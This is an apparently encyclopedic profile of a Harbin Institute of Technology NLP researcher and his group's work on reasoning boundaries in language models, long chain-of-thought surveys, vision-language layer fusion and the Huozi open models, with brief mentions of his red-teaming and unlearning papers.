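In the tests in chapter 6, ChatGPT correctly worked out that (175 × 45 + 15) / 5 is 1,578, while YouChat answered 584 and Perplexity AI 787.5. But ChatGPT failed a question from China's civil service exam. An organisation divides 65 new graduates among seven departments, and the question asks for the smallest number the administrative department can get if it gets more than any other. The answer is 11, because if it got 10, the other six could have at most 9 each, which makes only 64. ChatGPT misread the condition rather than miscalculating. It assumed that the department must get more than all the others combined, and answered 33.

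The criticism was fair, if slightly overstated, as a description of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it has not held up as a claim about what generative models can ever do. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and reached the gold-medal standard. It wrote full proofs in ordinary language, and the contest's graders marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. Connecting models to other software has proved useful, as Che and Ming Liu expected, but a generative model can also do difficult logical reasoning in plain text.

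### The forecast for 2025

Chapter 1 also contains a prediction about the next change of paradigm, or basic approach, in NLP. Che and his co-authors divided the history of the field into five stages:

| Stage | Dates | Length given in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale expert knowledge | 1950–1990 | 40 years |
| Shallow machine learning | 1990–2010 | 20 years |
| Deep learning | 2010–2017 | About 10 years |
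| Pre-trained language models | 2018–2023 | 5 years |
| ChatGPT | 2023–? | Perhaps 2 to 3 years |

Each stage seemed to last about half as long as the one before, so they made what they called a bold prediction that something would replace the ChatGPT approach by about 2025.

The halving pattern is weaker than it looks. By the report's own dates, deep learning lasted seven years, not ten, so the next stage was only about 30% shorter. The pattern also depends on how the stages are divided. Lecture slides on Shandong University's website give the same dates for the first three stages but no end date for the fourth, which began in 2018. By those dates, the age of pre-trained models has already lasted longer than the age of deep learning. Halving also cannot continue for long, because stages of 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, starting in 2023, would take the field through infinitely many paradigms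 by 2028.

Even so, an important change did come at about the right time, with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps towards an answer) before they reply. Much of the reward comes from getting a checkable answer right, as in mathematics or programming, rather than from pleasing a human rater.

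Whether this counts as a new paradigm depends on which of the report's standards is used. Reasoning models would not get a new row in the table of ways to store knowledge, because their knowledge is still in their parameters and people still retrieve it in ordinary language. The list of stages uses a looser standard. Che and his co-authors counted ChatGPT as a new stage, although it was a pre-trained model with further training on instructions and human preferences. Training on checkable answers is a change of similar size, so by that standard the forecast was about right, although the halving pattern was weak evidence for it.

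## Research on how large language models reason

Che's group was already studying chains of thought when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In October 2023 he had co-written a paper on prompting models to reason across languages. Much of the group's later work is about where this kind of reasoning fails, a concern Che had raised in 2023 when he complained that generative models were weak at arithmetic and logic.

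### Students and collaborators

In January 2026, dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, listed 45 preprints from 2025 under Che's name. He was the last author of 25 of them. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually a senior researcher who guided it.

Qiguang Chen, the first author of the group's main papers on reasoning, earned a first degree at HIT and became a doctoral student there in September 2023. Xiao Xu, also at SCIR, works on models that combine images with text. Che probably supervises both, since they work in his laboratory and he is a corresponding author of their papers, but the papers do not list supervisors. Libo Qin, who shared equal credit with Che for N-LTP, now works at Central South University in Changsha and is often a corresponding author with Che.

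### The reasoning boundary

A model may be able to multiply large numbers and plan a solution in several steps, yet fail at a problem that requires both. In *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (2024), Chen, Qin and colleagues tried to measure the limits of such abilities and predict how those limits combine. Che was the last of the five authors, who presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

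They defined a model's "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which it still reaches a chosen accuracy. For a model *m*, a task *t* and an accuracy *K*:

B(t | m) = the largest *d* for which Acc(t | d, m) = K

The difficulty *d* can be the number of steps in a problem or the size of its numbers. The researchers used two values of *K*, 90% and 10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, got more than 90% of multiplications right when the product was at most 220,000, but fewer than 10% when it was above 2 million. When planning solutions to word problems, it was more than 90% accurate for fewer than two steps and less than 10% accurate for more than four.

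Asking the model several times and taking its most common answer raised accuracy considerably between the two thresholds, but did not help beyond the 10% limit.

For a problem that needs both calculation (*c*) and planning (*p*), the proposed formula is:

B(c, p) ≈ 1 / [N₁ / (B(c) − b₁) + N₂ / (B(p) − b₂)]

The constants N and b put the two skills on a common scale, since one limit is the size of a product and the other a number of steps. After that rescaling, the formula is simply:

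1 / B(c, p) ≈ 1 / B(c) + 1 / B(p)

Suppose a model's rescaled limits are 6 for calculation and 3 for planning. Its combined limit is 1 / (1/6 + 1/3) = 2, which is lower than either. Doubling the calculation limit to 12 raises the combined limit only to 2.4, but doubling the planning limit to 6 raises it to 3, so improving the weaker skill helps more. Giving the model a calculator makes its calculation limit practically infinite. The first term disappears, and the combined limit becomes 3, the limit for planning alone.

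Chen and his co-authors used this reasoning to explain why some prompting methods work better than others. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigGSM, their own set of 610 mathematical word problems with between 1 and 16 steps:

| Method | What the model does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Reasons in prose | 57.00 |
| Least-to-most | Splits the problem into smaller questions | 58.25 |
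| Complex chain of thought | Follows examples with more, smaller steps | 59.78 |
| MARP | Does more in each step, within stated limits | 64.37 |
| Tool use | Leaves the calculations to a tool | 71.64 |
| Program of thought | Writes its reasoning as a program | 78.25 |
| Program of thought with MARP | Combines the last method with MARP's limits | 80.55 |

Tools and programs both remove the limit on calculation. Programs also make planning easier because code is clearer and shorter than prose. Splitting a problem into small questions makes each one easier but leaves more of them to plan, which may be why this method improved results so little.

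MARP ("minimum acceptable reasoning paths"), the team's method, prompts the model to do as much as it can in each step, but no more than five basic operations and no multiplication of 150,000 or above. It added 7.4 points to ordinary chain of thought and 2.3 points to program of thought, though the smaller gain is within the margin of error.

The full study covered 27 models, from small open ones to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The five types of task were arithmetic, mathematical word problems, word problems in several languages, medical knowledge, and questions that require linking several facts. Most of the detailed experiments used only GPT-3.5-Turbo. None of the open models reached 90% accuracy at any level of difficulty.

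Chen and colleagues reported that the formula closely matched the limits they observed. However, they had first fitted its constants to a development set or, where there was none, to 20% of the test data, which makes the match weaker evidence for the formula. The formula also assumes that the skills are independent, and they acknowledged that they had not studied how one skill might affect another.

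The mathematical derivation also has a gap. It assumes that the combined limit is a sum of simpler limits, then applies the same rule to the reciprocal of the limit, but the two assumptions cannot in general both be true. The formula is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb that fits the data. The paper's checklist describes it as largely empirical.

### Images and reasoning models

The group extended the framework the next year in *RBF++* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 38 models and 13 tasks, including questions about images. A model's ability to interpret a picture is hard to express as a limit, so they represented it with a constant, estimated from how well the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

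Some of the earlier advice did not carry over to illustrated questions. GPT-4o did worse on them when it wrote programs than when it reasoned in ordinary language, and it made 7% more errors in individual steps. A program can do arithmetic perfectly but does not help a model recognize what is in a picture. The original MARP prompt also scored 67.82%, slightly below the 68.68% for ordinary chain of thought. A new version with explicit instructions about perception and knowledge reached 73.77%.

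The team also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, and found that one of R1's limits was about 100 times higher. The paper is inconsistent about which limit this was. Its introduction says that reinforcement learning greatly raised the 10% limit and hardly changed the 90% limit, but a later passage says that the 90% limit benefited more. The first account would mean that R1 sometimes solves much harder problems, and the second that it solves them reliably.

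### Long and short chains of thought

Reasoning models write chains of thought that are much longer than those of the models in the 2024 study and differ in other ways too. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 900 papers and proposes defining these long chains by how their steps connect. The paper has ten authors, with Che again listed last.

In their scheme, a short chain of thought has at most *k* steps, where *k* cannot exceed a fairly low limit, B_s. Each step leads only to the next, and the model never returns to an earlier one. A long chain relaxes all three conditions:

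- **Depth:** the limit on the number of steps rises to B_l, which is much larger than B_s.
- **Exploration:** one step can lead to several alternatives.
- **Reflection:** the model can go back to an earlier step, check it and correct it.

A model might be asked to find two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. With a long chain of reasoning, it might try 9 and 11, get 99, and move on to 8 and 12. If it wrongly wrote that 8 × 12 is 91, it could check the multiplication, correct it to 96, and go on to the answer, 7 and 13. With a short chain, it would have to reach 7 and 13 directly and could not recover from a mistake.

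The survey uses these conditions to argue that long reasoning developed gradually and did not begin with OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method, explored alternatives but did not reflect on them. Graph of Thoughts added reflection but still lacked depth. Exploration and reflection are fairly clear tests, but depth is less clear because the survey gives no general values for B_s and B_l.

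Researchers disagree about how models acquire these habits. DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha moment", when a model in training began to reconsider its answers without being shown how. Other teams reproduced this, but one group found that models wrote similar passages of reconsideration before any reinforcement learning, and that these often did not lead to a correct answer. That group thought the answers grew longer during training because the model was learning to earn rewards, not because it was reflecting more.

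### When more reasoning stops helping

A model can use more computing power on a question by writing a longer chain of thought. Several studies in the survey found that this improves accuracy up to a point and then reduces it, an effect researchers call overthinking.

One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of having no errors, but a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance. Reflection can correct some of these errors.

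Chen and his co-authors also used their reasoning boundary to explain overthinking. Smaller steps make each calculation easier, but more steps are harder to plan, so accuracy falls once the plan exceeds the model's limit. Their 2024 paper had found that accuracy in earlier teams' results rose and then fell as the worked examples in a prompt contained more steps.

Two studies in the survey found no significant relation between reasoning length and accuracy. But a test that mixes easy and hard problems could hide overthinking, because the best length depends on the model and the problem.

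A model can also make several attempts at the same question. This raises the chance that at least one is right, but something still has to pick out the right one, and if every attempt is wrong, no method of choosing will help. The survey gives a formula from related work by Chen, in which accuracy after *N* attempts is proportional to:

m / (k / log N + b)²

Here *m*, *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the model. As *N* grows, *k* / log *N* shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches an upper limit of *m* / *b*². Because the expression depends on the logarithm of *N*, each further gain requires many more attempts.

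Work by other researchers supports the general idea of a reasoning boundary. One team built a test called GSM-Infinite and also found different limits for different levels of accuracy. Another found that models' ability to add several numbers is limited because they look only one digit ahead. Neither finding is evidence that the 2024 formula combines such limits correctly.

The survey appeared in the journal *Science China Information Sciences* in 2026. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), a chemistry study, cites it. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites both the survey and the boundary framework.

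### Combining layers of vision and language models

Xiao Xu's work concerns an earlier stage, in which a model combines what it extracts from an image with what it extracts from text. Neural networks process input in successive layers, which contain different levels of information. Some models use only the last layer of the image and text networks, so they may lose useful information from the others.

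BridgeTower, which Xu and Che published with other researchers in 2023, used the top six layers of each network, connecting each layer to one layer of a third network that combined images and text. *Manager* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made these connections more flexible. Its other two authors were Che and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore, where Xu was a visitor.

In their design, every layer of the combining network can draw on all six layers. A small component called the "manager" sets the weight of each of the six separately for each word or piece of the image. The team's first version also reused the output of all earlier combining layers and did worse than BridgeTower. They found this extra information largely redundant and kept only the output of the previous combining layer.

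The improvement over BridgeTower was small. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 75.91% to 76.65%, and average recall for matching photographs with captions rose from 93.33% to 93.97%. The team then added managers to LLaVA-OV, a model that connects an image network to an LLM, and reported better performance across 20 datasets. Managers also worked well with the common technique of dividing a high-resolution image into sections, because this adds visual detail while the managers add information from more layers.

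### Surveys of language tasks and scientific research

Two other surveys cover wider subjects. One is *Large Language Models Meet NLP* (2024), which covers LLMs and traditional NLP tasks. Qin was the first of its nine authors, who also included Che.

*AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on which Che is last author, reviews more than 950 papers on the use of AI in science. It divides the subject into understanding scientific material, surveying the literature, making discoveries, writing papers and reviewing them. Some of the systems it describes imitate a research team by giving several AI agents different roles, including that of peer reviewer. Its priorities for future work include models that can explain their results and systems that can adapt during an experiment.

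### Recent papers

Several of Che's papers from late 2025 continue the work on limits. *Aware First, Think Less*, with Chen as first author, is about how models can reason more efficiently by recognising their own boundaries. *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, also led by Chen, examines long chains of thought in diffusion language models, which refine many parts of a text at once instead of writing it from left to right.

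*Program of Actions*, a 2026 journal article Che wrote with Dechuan Teng and Zheng Yan, is closer to his earlier work. It describes a "semantic action parser" that keeps track of a conversation by generating code. Three years earlier, Che and Ming Liu had written that parsing no longer needed dedicated research. The 2026 article is still about a form of parsing, but the parser produces a program that a computer can use instead of a tree of grammatical relations.

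### Safety

Che has co-written some work on AI safety, but it is a small part of his output. The most recent is a 2026 article on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget harmful material. Its title, "The gains do not make up for the losses", states its conclusion. Weixiang Zhao was the first of eight authors and Che the last.

He also co-wrote a long survey of red teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, with Honglin Mu and ten others. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. The same year, he was last author of a conference paper, also written with Mu, on one way of getting past a model's safeguards.

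His work closest to human values is *AIR* (2025), which studies the preference data developers use to train models to give answers people like. Che was twelfth of its fourteen authors. None of the titles dblp lists for him between 2023 and 2025 is about the truthfulness of models.

### Huozi

SCIR has also released its own open language models under the name Huozi (活字, "movable type"). The files of *Huozi 3.0* date from February and March 2024, and the centre uploaded *huozi3.5* that September. The later model works in Chinese and English, and its licence allows anyone to use and modify it.

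Huozi 3.5 has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time, so it needs less computing power to run, according to SourcePulse's *huozi by HIT-SCIR*. Its developers trained it further on Chinese text and aimed to improve its knowledge, mathematics, programming and ability to follow instructions. The centre released the models in its own name, and Che's publication list has no paper devoted to them. He was a senior member of the centre at the time, but his role in Huozi is unclear.
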